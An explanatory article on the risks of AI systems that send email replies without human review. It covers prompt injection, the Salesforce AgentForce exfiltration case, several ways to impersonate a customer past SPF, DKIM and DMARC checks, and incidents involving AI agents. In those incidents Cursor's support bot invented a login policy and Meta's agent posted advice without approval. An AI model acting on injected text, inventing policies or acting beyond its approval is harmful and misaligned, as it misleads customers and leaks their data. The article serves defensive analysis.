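# Automatic AI Replies to Untrusted Messages: Risks of Sending Without Review

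## What happens between an incoming message and an automatic AI reply?

An automatic AI reply is a message that a language model writes and software sends in answer to an incoming message, without a person approving it. Companies use them mainly in customer support, for email, help-desk tickets and chat, and some people let an AI assistant answer messages in their own inbox. The older out-of-office notice sends everyone the same text, whereas a language model writes a new reply each time, after reading the incoming message and often much of the owner's private records. Anyone who knows the address can write to such a system, so a stranger can try to make it disclose private data, state falsehoods in its owner's name, or flood third parties with mail.

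A reply pipeline is the chain of software that receives a message, looks up information, has a model write an answer and sends it. Intercom's *Resolve email tickets with Fin* describes how Fin, the company's AI support product, reads incoming email, drafts a reply from the client company's knowledge base and sends it from that client's domain.

The example throughout is an invented online shop. Software answers 1,000 messages a day from the shop's support mailbox and can look up orders, delivery addresses and earlier correspondence. A customer writes to ask where her parcel is and which address it is going to, and the software replies without anyone at the shop reading her message or the answer.

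### The path of one message

The message first reaches the shop's mail server. The customer supplied nearly all of it, including the subject line, the body, any attachment, the list of people in copy, and the sender's name and address. How well a dishonest writer can fake that name and address depends on the receiving server's checks. The message then goes through filters. Beth-Ann Sher, in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over email*, describes two of them in Intercom's product. One scores all inbound mail for things like malware and hidden links. The other, itself an AI system, decides whether each message is spam before the software opens a conversation. A polite question from a stranger should pass both, since a support mailbox exists to answer strangers.

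An ordinary rule, called the trigger, then determines whether the model receives the message. Zendesk's *Managing AI agents connected to email channels* gives one such rule in full. (An "agent" in the industry is a language model that can operate software tools.) The rule fires when a public comment arrives by email on a new or open ticket, the help desk's record of one customer's problem. It passes on the ticket's title, the latest comment and some identifying data, including the roles of the people involved, so that the software can ignore messages from the company's own staff. The shop's owner controls the rule, but the customer controls the title and comment and can make the rule fire by sending an email.

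To answer the customer, the pipeline needs her order, so it must first identify her. It usually relies on the sender's address. Sher notes that Fin treats whoever sent the message as the customer, and it cannot identify the real customer if a colleague forwarded the email. The pipeline's data scope is the set of records and messages it can read while answering one message. The owner sets this scope, which can be as narrow as a single order or as wide as the whole mailbox. People outside the shop wrote much of the text in these records, even though it looks like the shop's own data. Customers typed their own names and delivery notes, and strangers wrote about half of the earlier correspondence.

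Software next assembles the context, meaning everything the model will see. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a security study of email agents, write the context at step *t* as

*C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩

Here *P* is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the agent's role and limits. *I* is the user's current instruction, such as a request to summarise the latest mail. *M*ₜ is the mailbox content retrieved so far, including message bodies, headers and attachments, and Ω is the set of available tools, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the attacker knows only the victim's email address and controls only the text of the emails that end up in *M*ₜ, while a user may be present to supply *I*. In the shop's pipeline, no user is present because the owner wrote *I* once, when setting up the system. Only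 *M*ₜ changes from one message to the next, and outsiders can add text to it.

The model now generates either text or a request to use a tool. It cannot access the mailbox itself, so the surrounding software carries out the request. This can happen several times. If the model first requests the customer's earlier messages, the software fetches them, adds them to *M*ₜ and runs the model again, so each round may bring in more text by outsiders. No single person controls the output, because the owner's instructions and the customer's question both shape it, and a note that somebody else left in a record two years ago may also do so.

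The reply also needs one or more destination addresses. In the simplest design, program code copies the address from the incoming message, so whoever wrote that message chooses where the reply goes. By default, Fin replies to everyone on the thread, and it replies even when its own address was only in copy, though an administrator can restrict both behaviours. Other designs let the model choose the recipient. In the mailbox operations that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent fills in the recipient field when it creates a draft. The destination then depends on whatever in the context influenced the model.

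Finally, the system sends the reply under the shop's name. Intercom has its clients authenticate their domain so that answers come from the normal support address, and Microsoft requires a dedicated application user, a kind of staff account for software, to send mail on the organisation's behalf. The recipient therefore gets a technically genuine message, whatever it contains. Fin adds a sentence disclosing that an AI wrote the text.

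### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content

Most of what entered the model's context is untrusted input, meaning any text that someone other than the system's owner could have written. The customer's honest question counts too, because the term applies regardless of the writer's intentions.

Prompt injection is input text that a model treats as an instruction even though the writer has no authority to instruct the model. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form and the database executes them. Both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for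 napalm. He thinks confusing the two is harmful because developers who do so conclude that only the model's vendor needs to worry about prompt injection.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model takes in a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and computes how it is likely to continue. The system prompt, the customer's question and last year's correspondence all go into that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, and training makes models give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no code enforces.

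The shop also cannot just tell its model to ignore requests in the support mailbox, because incoming mail consists of requests. The shop may well want to act on "Please send it to my new address," for example. The model has to sort the requests it should meet from those it should not, using only the text.

Models have become better at resisting injections. Wu and colleagues found that crude injections, which simply tell the model what to do, rarely worked on recent models, although emails written to suit the mailbox setting succeeded in 73.54% of their controlled trials. The best recent result comes from an evaluation of Claude Code, a programming agent, which its maker, Anthropic, commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs. Willison discussed it in August 2026 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. None of 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded, in a mode where software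 instead of the user approves the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he doubts any version of that mode could stop.

Arithmetic supports his caution. Even 720 independent attempts without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (at 95% confidence), and these attempts were repeated runs of 72 scenarios, which are not independent. The real rate may be far lower, but at 0.4% an attacker would need roughly 250 messages on average for one success. Sending them costs almost nothing, and they would equal a quarter of the shop's daily mail. The result also comes from code repositories, so it does not carry over directly to mailboxes. It does suggest that the failure rate depends heavily on the model and the safeguards around it, so a figure measured on one system should not be assumed to hold for others.

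Injected text can reach the model through stored records as well as through the message it is answering. Willison describes an attack on AgentForce, the AI agent of the sales-software company Salesforce, that Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported in 2025. The hostile text came in through a public web form for sales enquiries and stayed in the company's records until an employee asked the AI about that enquiry. The shop's earlier correspondence could also contain hostile text that the model reads during a later lookup.

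### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction does damage only if the system has something to give away and some means of giving it. Willison names three conditions which together let an attacker steal data, and calls them the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally, in a way that could carry the data out.

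The shop's pipeline has access to private data in its orders, addresses and old correspondence, takes in untrusted content with every message it receives, and can send data out by replying. A mailbox with a send function meets all three conditions without any added features. It doesn't even need an order database, because stored mail is itself private data and tends to include invoices and password resets.

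In many AI products, the third condition is the hardest for an attacker to meet. In the Salesforce case, the attackers had to register an expired domain that Salesforce's security rules still allowed, then make the AI display an image whose web address contained customers' email addresses. An attacker does not need these steps when replies are automatic, because the system already writes messages from private records and sends them to the person who wrote in.

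Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. An automatic reply system cannot remove it entirely, because a system that sends nothing is only a drafting aid. The owner can still limit what the system reads, what it sends, and where it sends it.

The three conditions also cover only data theft. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD turned off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear when asked, according to a passage from *The Economist* that Willison quotes. A bot doesn't need private data to do that or to make a false promise in the shop's name.

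### Four degrees of autonomy

The pipeline's designers choose whether a person reviews replies before they are sent. A drafts-only pipeline cannot send messages. It saves each reply in a folder, and staff decide whether to use it. If every reply needs approval, the pipeline can send messages but holds each one until someone releases it. If only some replies need approval, a rule holds back certain kinds, such as those about refunds, and the pipeline sends the rest immediately. A fully automatic pipeline sends every reply without human review.

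The best available count of fully automated email agents comes from Wu and colleagues, who examined 63 email-agent applications. In 57 of them (90.48%), the agent can carry out mailbox operations without the user confirming each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations.

Wu and colleagues searched the software-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face for keywords related to language models, email and agents, then reviewed code and documentation by hand, which left 104 candidates. They kept the 63 that connected a model to a working email service and completed the tested workflow with a test mailbox. Fifty of these had both an official website or similar public presence and a history of published versions, so most were more than abandoned demonstrations. The median project had 5,323 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark that the researchers treat as a measure of visibility,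 not use.

The figure shows that developers of email agents seldom build in an approval step, but it covers only applications found on two developer sites. It does not measure the share of companies, mailboxes or messages that runs without approval, since one commercial help desk may handle more mail than dozens of these projects together. "Fully automated" also does not mean quite the same as replying automatically, because many of these agents act when their own user asks for something and would not answer a stranger's message unprompted.

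Three large help-desk vendors offer fully automatic replies in late 2026, and the vendors differ mainly in what an administrator has to do to enable them. Fin does not answer email until someone configures it and sets it live. It then immediately starts answering new messages that match the chosen audience. An administrator can also turn on a setting that stops Fin from processing mail that fails DMARC, a standard check of whether a message comes from the domain it claims.

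Microsoft lets administrators of Dynamics 365, its customer-service software, choose a level of automation for each line of business. "Full" sends the AI's replies without review. "Require agent confirmation" has a human representative review and send each draft. "Shadow mode", still a preview feature, shows what the AI would have done on live cases without sending anything, and "Disabled" turns drafting off. A company can send replies unreviewed for one product line and have people review them for another. Microsoft's *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026), a notice dated September 1, gives September 30 as the general availability date for a version that handles customer emails from start to finish, by default without opening a case.

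Zendesk has removed the most steps. It describes its AI agents as resolving issues "without human intervention". Clients used to have to connect each agent to the email channel by hand, but Zendesk (2026) announced in April that email agents created from May 11 onward would come already connected, with the trigger included. Administrators still control which addresses the agent serves.

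## What is gained by sending replies unreviewed, and what goes wrong without an attacker?

The best argument for automatic replies is the cost of having a person review them first. If the shop's staff spend 60 seconds checking each draft against the order and approving it, 1,000 drafts a day take 16.7 hours of labour. Two people who each reviewed for eight hours without a break would get through 960, so the backlog would grow by 40 drafts a day. At an assumed labour cost of $20 an hour, review adds 33 cents to each reply, or about $122,000 a year.

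Review also makes customers wait. Suppose mail arrives evenly around the clock and the reviewers work a single eight-hour shift. About 667 messages arrive while nobody is on duty, and their senders wait eight hours on average before anyone starts on the backlog. An automatic reply can go out within minutes, even at night and on public holidays. Automatic replies can also keep pace with surges in messages. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, receives up to a million support chats a day during big sales. Taobao had about 38,000 support workers in 2024, a workforce few other companies could afford.

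Without automatic replies, customers would hear from staff, who may be new, tired or busy with other customers. People pick the wrong name from an autocomplete list, paste one customer's details into another's answer, and believe fraudsters with a good story. A program that copies the reply destination from the incoming message never mistypes it. Staff don't always leave customers happy, either. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Taobao chats handled by human workers, customers gave one or two points out of five in 35% of the chats they rated, and 38% of customers came back about the same problem within three days.

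Software gives more uniform answers than a team of people does, though a language model may word the same answer differently each time. If the owner corrects a sentence about refunds in the knowledge base, every later reply can use the correction without anyone retraining staff. But mistakes also reach more customers. An employee who misunderstands the refund rule misleads only the customers she serves, while a pipeline that gets it wrong misleads 50 people a day if 5% of the shop's mail is about refunds.

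### What studies of customer service have measured

Much of the evidence on AI in customer service concerns tools that suggest text for a person to send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers during the staggered introduction of an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but slightly worse. This result supports giving staff an assistant, but it does not measure the effect of removing the staff.

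Ni and colleagues found smaller effects. In early 2024 Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 Taobao support workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used the assistant in only about a fifth of chats. Access shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or just under six seconds, and raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that using the assistant in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.2%. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before, which Ni and colleagues attribute to Alibaba's service rules, since the assistant could not, for example, make a customer eligible for a refund.

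These averages combine very different results for different workers. Customer ratings rose by 0.812 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings beforehand, and fell by 0.283 points for the highest-rated fifth. The assistant seems to have disrupted how the highest-rated workers switched between chats. When they used it, they spent longer away in other chats and answered more slowly when they returned.

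Workers in Wang and colleagues' Taobao data spent 248 seconds of active time on an average chat, or about 69 hours per 1,000 chats. If an AI wrote complete replies and staff spent only a minute per chat checking them, drafting would save about 52 hours and dropping the review would save another 17, so most of the possible saving would not require sending replies unreviewed. The 52-hour estimate is optimistic, though. Ni and colleagues measured savings of a few percent, with an assistant that helped only at the start of the chat, and workers still had to seek approval from sellers or internal systems for the solutions they proposed.

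Evidence on AI that answers customers itself is scarcer. The most useful study is Wang and colleagues' own experiment, which ran on Taobao from August 15 to 31, 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI system that answered standardised questions, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Nobody approved the AI's messages before they went out, so they count as automatic replies, but a supervisor could take over a conversation at any time. Monitoring software also called in the supervisor when a question exceeded the AI's abilities or a customer became frustrated.

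In chats about questions that Alibaba considered suitable for the AI, which made up only 5.8% of all chats, conversations became 16.8% shorter and ratings fell by 0.412 points. The share of customers who came back did not change measurably. The supervising workers had more attention left for their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in ratings.

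The AI finished only 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. The researchers compared each group of chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |
| Software called in a person because the question was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
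| Software called in a person because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.928 |
| A person stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

Chats that the AI finished alone come closest to a test of sending without review. Customers finished in about a third of the time and came back no more often, but they were much less satisfied. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the AI's manner more than its answers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the researchers matched similar chats afterwards instead of assigning them at random, and only 17% of chats in the data received a rating. Models have improved a great deal since August 2024, and a current one would probably finish far more than 35% of such chats, but it is harder to guess whether customers would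 like its replies better.

Many owners may want the AI to send first and a person to help if something goes wrong. A person who arrives after several bad answers has a harder job than one who could have stopped the first. When supervisors took over chats with frustrated customers, they answered more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find out what the problem was or to propose a solution. The researchers think the supervisors saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Supervisors did better when they stepped in early, on their own initiative.

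Alibaba has an interest in these results, and some of its employees co-wrote both papers. But workers were assigned at random, and some of the published findings are unflattering to the product. Companies' own announcements give outsiders much less to check. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Michael Truell, who runs the company behind the programming tool Cursor, said in December 2025 that its internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets. Those tickets came from colleagues, who are more forgiving than customers and easier to reach if an answer is wrong. The percentage also doesn't measure how many answers were right.

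Some work has gone back to people. According to Amiram Shachar, head of the security company Upwind, the payments company Klarna reversed course in February 2025 on replacing all its human support workers, after complaints about false answers from its chatbot (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Shachar is an outsider, and Klarna may have had other reasons. DPD's decision to turn off its swearing bot is a clearer case of a company withdrawing an automatic system because of what it wrote.

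### Invented policies

In April 2025 some of Cursor's customers noticed that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no new policy, and Sam was an AI. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and Truell apologised publicly, as Goldman recounts.

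Nobody had tried to trick the bot. Customers had asked an honest question, and the company did not yet know the answer. A language model writes plausible text whether or not its context contains the relevant facts, and when that text is false, it is called a hallucination. A policy change is a plausible explanation for a sudden logout, but the real cause seems to have been a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of several operations finishes first. According to the report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the bug created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

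The reply angered customers and may have delayed the fix. A puzzled employee might have passed the complaint to an engineer, whereas the bot told customers that the software was working as intended. A reviewer could have stopped the email, but only if they knew Cursor's login policy well enough to notice that the email described one that did not exist, and reviewers miss errors too. Cursor kept using AI as the first filter for its support email. Truell said the company now labelled AI email replies as AI-generated and had refunded the developer who raised the issue.

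### Promises the owner has to pay for

Cursor could disown its invented policy and apologise because the policy took something away from customers. Disowning an invented benefit is more expensive. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied for the reduction on November 17, but Air Canada refused.

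The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, and that the airline had made it negligently. Moffatt also had to show that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that the airline therefore had to take reasonable care to ensure its statements were accurate.

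Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

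He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, consisting of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees. Strictly speaking, the damages compensated Moffatt for relying on false information and did not enforce the chatbot's promise. But Rivers calculated them as the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, so the effect was much the same. (The calculation is also a reminder that people make mistakes in documents that matter. The fares, charges and taxes that the decision itemises give damages of C$670.88, and two slips in addition of C$10 each account for the difference.)

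This is a trivial sum for an airline. At C$25 an hour, it would pay for about 32 hours of review, enough to cover two days of the shop's mail. If occasional payments of this size were the only risk, reviewing every reply would hardly be worth the money. The reasoning matters more than the amount because it would apply to every customer who acted on the same wrong answer. Some shops also sell things that cost far more than a flight to Toronto.

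The decision's reach is less certain. Business Law Today notes that the decision does not come from a court, and a small-claims tribunal does not bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but did not submit the relevant text, so Rivers never had to decide whether such a clause could have protected the airline. Negligence depends on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly would have a better defence, but the decision does not indicate how much testing would be enough.

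Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which had mostly concerned tools that people programmed in advance. That difference is awkward for owners of reply pipelines because they can't read every possible answer from a language model beforehand, as they could with a fixed script. They can check a reply before the customer sees it only if the pipeline holds it for review.

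Rivers's reasoning seems to apply to an automatic email at least as well as to a website. The shop's reply comes from its own address, answers one customer's question and refers to her order, so she has more reason to rely on it than on a general page about deliveries.

### Other people's data and the wrong readers

A reply can be accurate and still do harm if it describes another customer's order. Suppose two of the shop's customers are named Maria Santos. One of them asks where her parcel is, writing from a new email address without giving an order number. The pipeline searches by name, and the model answers from the other woman's order, revealing that woman's address. The model may also confuse two records in its context, for instance because someone pasted another customer's details into an earlier message. A narrow data scope helps because the model cannot disclose a record it never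 received.

In other cases, the reply contains the right customer's data but goes to too many people. Fin answers everyone on the thread by default, which is useful when a customer has copied in a colleague. But a customer may have copied in her partner last year, when they were complaining about a joint order, and the two may have since separated. If she now asks on the same thread which address her parcel is going to, the automatic reply reveals her new address to her former partner, even though nobody has impersonated anyone. An employee might notice the second name in the copy line.

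Such errors may be unlikely in any one reply, but the shop sends 365,000 replies a year. If one in 10,000 disclosed someone else's data, there would be about three disclosures a month.

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had asked on an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen the agent's response, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking for approval. An employee followed the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours Meta employees had access to company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident from internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

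Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Both assurances come from Meta. Clayton added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident by doing further checks.

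That defence is reasonable as far as it goes, but a reply can lead to harm even when the agent does nothing else. The agent changed none of Meta's access settings itself, but an employee with the power to make changes trusted its advice. The post carried a footer disclosing that a bot had written it, and Clayton said the employee's own response showed awareness of this, but the employee still followed the advice. A customer of the shop would have even less chance of checking an answer, since she cannot see the shop's systems.

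### Why a sent reply differs from a draft

A reviewer who notices an error in a draft can deal with it in a minute, but once the recipient's mail server has accepted an email, the shop has no general way to delete it. Gmail's "undo" button works only because Gmail holds the message for a few seconds before sending it, and Outlook's recall function generally works only between mailboxes in the same organisation. On a chat platform, the owner may be able to remove a message, but the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot.

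The shop can send a correction, but whether it helps depends on the mistake. A correction can repair a false statement until the customer acts on it. Moffatt booked the outward flight on the day of the chat and was due to leave the next day, so Air Canada would have had hours at most. It would have had five days before Moffatt bought the return ticket on November 16. A correction can't undo a disclosure of private data, because someone who has read a delivery address still knows it after deleting the email.

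Without review, an owner is also likely to hear about mistakes from the people they affect, which can take a long time. Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on February 5, 2023. On February 8, 89 days after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The shop would send 89,000 automatic replies in that time. If one customer in 1,000 asked the question that the model got wrong, 89 people would have received the same false promise.

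Staff can shorten this delay by reading a sample of replies after they have gone out. Reading 50 replies a day takes 50 minutes at a minute each. If a certain mistake occurs in 1% of replies, a random daily sample of 50 has a 97% chance of including it within a week. A mistake that occurs in one reply in 1,000 would take about three weeks on average to turn up. These figures assume that whoever reads the sample recognises the mistake. Sampling also protects only future customers, because earlier ones have already received the faulty replies.

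### Legal duties in the European Union

Liability for a false promise depends on national law, but two European laws impose more specific duties on automatic replies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a reply that reveals one customer's data to another will usually be a personal data breach. Article 4's definition covers breaches of security that lead to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident. Article 33 gives the shop 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the shop to tell the people affected without undue delay. The shop must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

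The same technical fault can therefore have very different legal consequences. Sending a parcel number to the wrong customer probably creates little risk. Sending a woman's new address to a violent former partner may put her in danger, and the shop would have to tell both her and the authority.

The deadline depends on when the shop becomes aware of the breach, and if nobody reads the replies, a leak may go unnoticed and therefore unreported. But Article 32 separately requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and a shop with no way to notice leaks would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate. A vendor that processes the shop's mail for it must inform the shop without undue delay once it learns of a breach, and the shop remains responsible for notifying the authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restricting notification to high-risk breaches and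 extending the deadline to 96 hours, so an owner needs to check which version is in force when a breach occurs.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction at the latest. An exception applies where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A fluent email signed "Sam" would probably not qualify. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. The provider is normally the vendor that develops the system and markets it under its own name, but a shop that builds a pipeline and runs it under its own name may well be the provider itself.

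Disclosing that an AI wrote a reply does not by itself relieve the owner of responsibility for its contents. Moffatt and Air Canada implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers of their AI tools' limitations, and a specific warning, such as that only staff can approve refunds, might change what a customer can reasonably believe. A standard line at the foot of every email seems less likely to do so, because learning that an AI wrote the shop's email gives a customer no particular reason to think that its promise of a refund is false.

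## What does a sender's address prove?

The shop's pipeline finds a customer's order by her email address, so anyone who can send email from that address, or appear to, may be able to read about her order. An email contains several names and addresses that could be mistaken for the sender's, and the standard security checks cover only some of them. A poorly designed pipeline may look up the order under one address and send the answer to another.

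### Five ways an email identifies its sender

When a mail server delivers a message, it first gives the receiving server an envelope return address, called MAIL FROM, which other servers use to report failed deliveries. The receiving server stores this address in the message as the Return-Path, and most people never see it. The message itself can carry four more identities:

- the From address, which mail programs show as the author's;
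- the display name beside it, which is free text such as "Maria Santos";
- the Sender address, an optional field for someone who sends a message on the author's behalf, such as an assistant;
- the Reply-To address, another optional field, which tells mail programs where the author wants answers to go.

The sender details in an email often differ for good reasons. If a theatre hires a mailing company to send its tickets, failed deliveries may go to the mailing company and replies to the box office, while the theatre appears as the author. But a dishonest writer can also make these details up. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, notes that existing email protocols don't restrict the envelope return address a sending server may give. The other details are just text in the message.

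### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Three standards let the receiving server check some of this. Each checks a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) using records that the domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a domain allows the connecting server to send its mail. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope return address, fetches the list, and looks for the connecting server's network address. SPF does not check the From address, so an attacker can register a domain, list their own server, pass SPF, and still put the customer's address in the From field.

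With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and certain header fields with a private key, and the signature names a domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since. But the signature can name any domain, including one the attacker owns.

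DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties these results to the From address. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current version, which replaced the 2015 specification in May 2026. The receiving server goes through four steps:

1. It takes the domain from the From address.
2. It looks in DNS for a DMARC record covering that domain. If there is none, DMARC does not apply.
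3. It collects every domain that SPF or DKIM has validated for this message.
4. It compares each of them with the From domain. The message passes if at least one is "aligned" with it.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment only requires them to belong to the same organisation's domain, so a signature from a company's "mail" subdomain can validate a message from its "news" subdomain. The domain's owner chooses between them, and nearly all owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient. But under relaxed alignment, anyone who gains control of one subdomain's records can send mail that passes as coming from any of the organisation's domains.

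The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks the message as suspicious, and "reject" means the owner considers every failure a clear sign that the use of its domain is not valid. The receiving server makes the final decision, and under the 2026 specification it must not reject a message solely because the policy is "reject". If it has no other information, it must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine".

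Herr and Levine are cautious because legitimate mail can also fail authentication. If a university forwards a graduate's mail to her private mailbox, the message arrives from the university's server, which the original sender's domain has not authorized, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature generally survives forwarding, but mailing lists cause further problems. Herr and Levine therefore advise against a "reject" policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, although large consumer mail systems began publishing one about ten years ago. They doubt their advice will change much and acknowledge that receiving servers often reject mailing-list messages because of the policy.

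The shop therefore cannot assume that its mail server has removed every forgery. If a customer's domain has the policy "none", the server must handle a message that fails DMARC as it would have without DMARC. But the shop's pipeline can use the DMARC result whatever the policy is. Herr and Levine recommend that the server record the result in a header field when it delivers a failed message. The pipeline can read that field, as long as it ignores any copy that the attacker wrote.

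Requiring a DMARC pass is safer than blocking only failures. Mail from a domain without a DMARC record neither passes nor fails, so a rule that blocks only failures would let through messages that forge such a domain. If 1% of the shop's legitimate mail did not pass, requiring a pass would leave ten messages a day for staff to answer, which seems acceptable.

Even a pass does not show which person wrote the message, because these checks do not cover the part of the address before the @ sign. If a customer uses a webmail provider, a pass links her message only to the provider, and the shop has to trust the provider to stop its other users from writing under her address. Nor does a pass show that the message is honest, since fraudsters can set up all three standards for their own domains.

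### Four kinds of impersonation

Suppose someone wants to find out where a customer now lives. She usually writes to the shop from her work address at a small firm of architects. The attacker could pose as her in four ways:

| Impersonation | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Reply sent to the From address | Reply sent to the Return-Path address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her display name on the attacker's own account | All can pass, for the attacker's domain or mail provider | Reaches the attacker | Reaches the attacker |
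| A domain that looks like her firm's | All can pass, for the similar-looking domain | Reaches the attacker | Reaches the attacker |
| Her exact address, forged in the From field | SPF and DKIM can pass for the attacker's domain; DMARC fails, or does not apply if her firm has no record | Reaches the real customer | Reaches the attacker, if the attacker gave their own envelope address |
| Her own account, which the attacker has stolen | All pass | Reaches her mailbox, which the attacker can read | Reaches her mailbox, which the attacker can read |

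In the first two rows, the attacker writes from an address they control, so every check can pass and the reply goes to them. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address false display names or similar-looking domains. The shop's protection depends on how it looks up the order. If program code compares the full address with the shop's records, an address with one changed letter matches nobody. If the pipeline searches by name, or lets the model judge whether the writer seems to be the customer, the attacker may well get her order.

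DMARC was designed to stop attackers from forging a customer's exact address. If a forged message still gets through, a reply to the From address goes to the real customer, who receives an answer to a question she never asked. To try to get the reply, the attacker can add a Reply-To address or copy in a second address. The copied address works against any pipeline that replies to everyone on the thread, as Fin does by default. An attacker who wants the shop to redirect a parcel may not need to see the reply.

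A message from the stolen account passes all three standards because it does come from the customer's account. The attacker can read the reply there and delete it before she notices. To catch this, the shop would need proof of identity that someone with access to her mailbox would not have, such as a code sent to her phone.

### Known gaps in the checks

The table applies to messages with one clear From address. CERT Coordination Center's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025), a security notice (VU#517845) sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes what can happen when a message lacks one.

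Email standards let a From field list several addresses, for instance when someone writes on behalf of a group. Many mail programs show only the last one, so someone with an ordinary account at a mail provider can make another person appear to be the only author. The provider may then sign the message and send it from an approved server, so the receiving system trusts it. In the notice's example, both addresses are at the same domain, so DMARC finds no mismatch.

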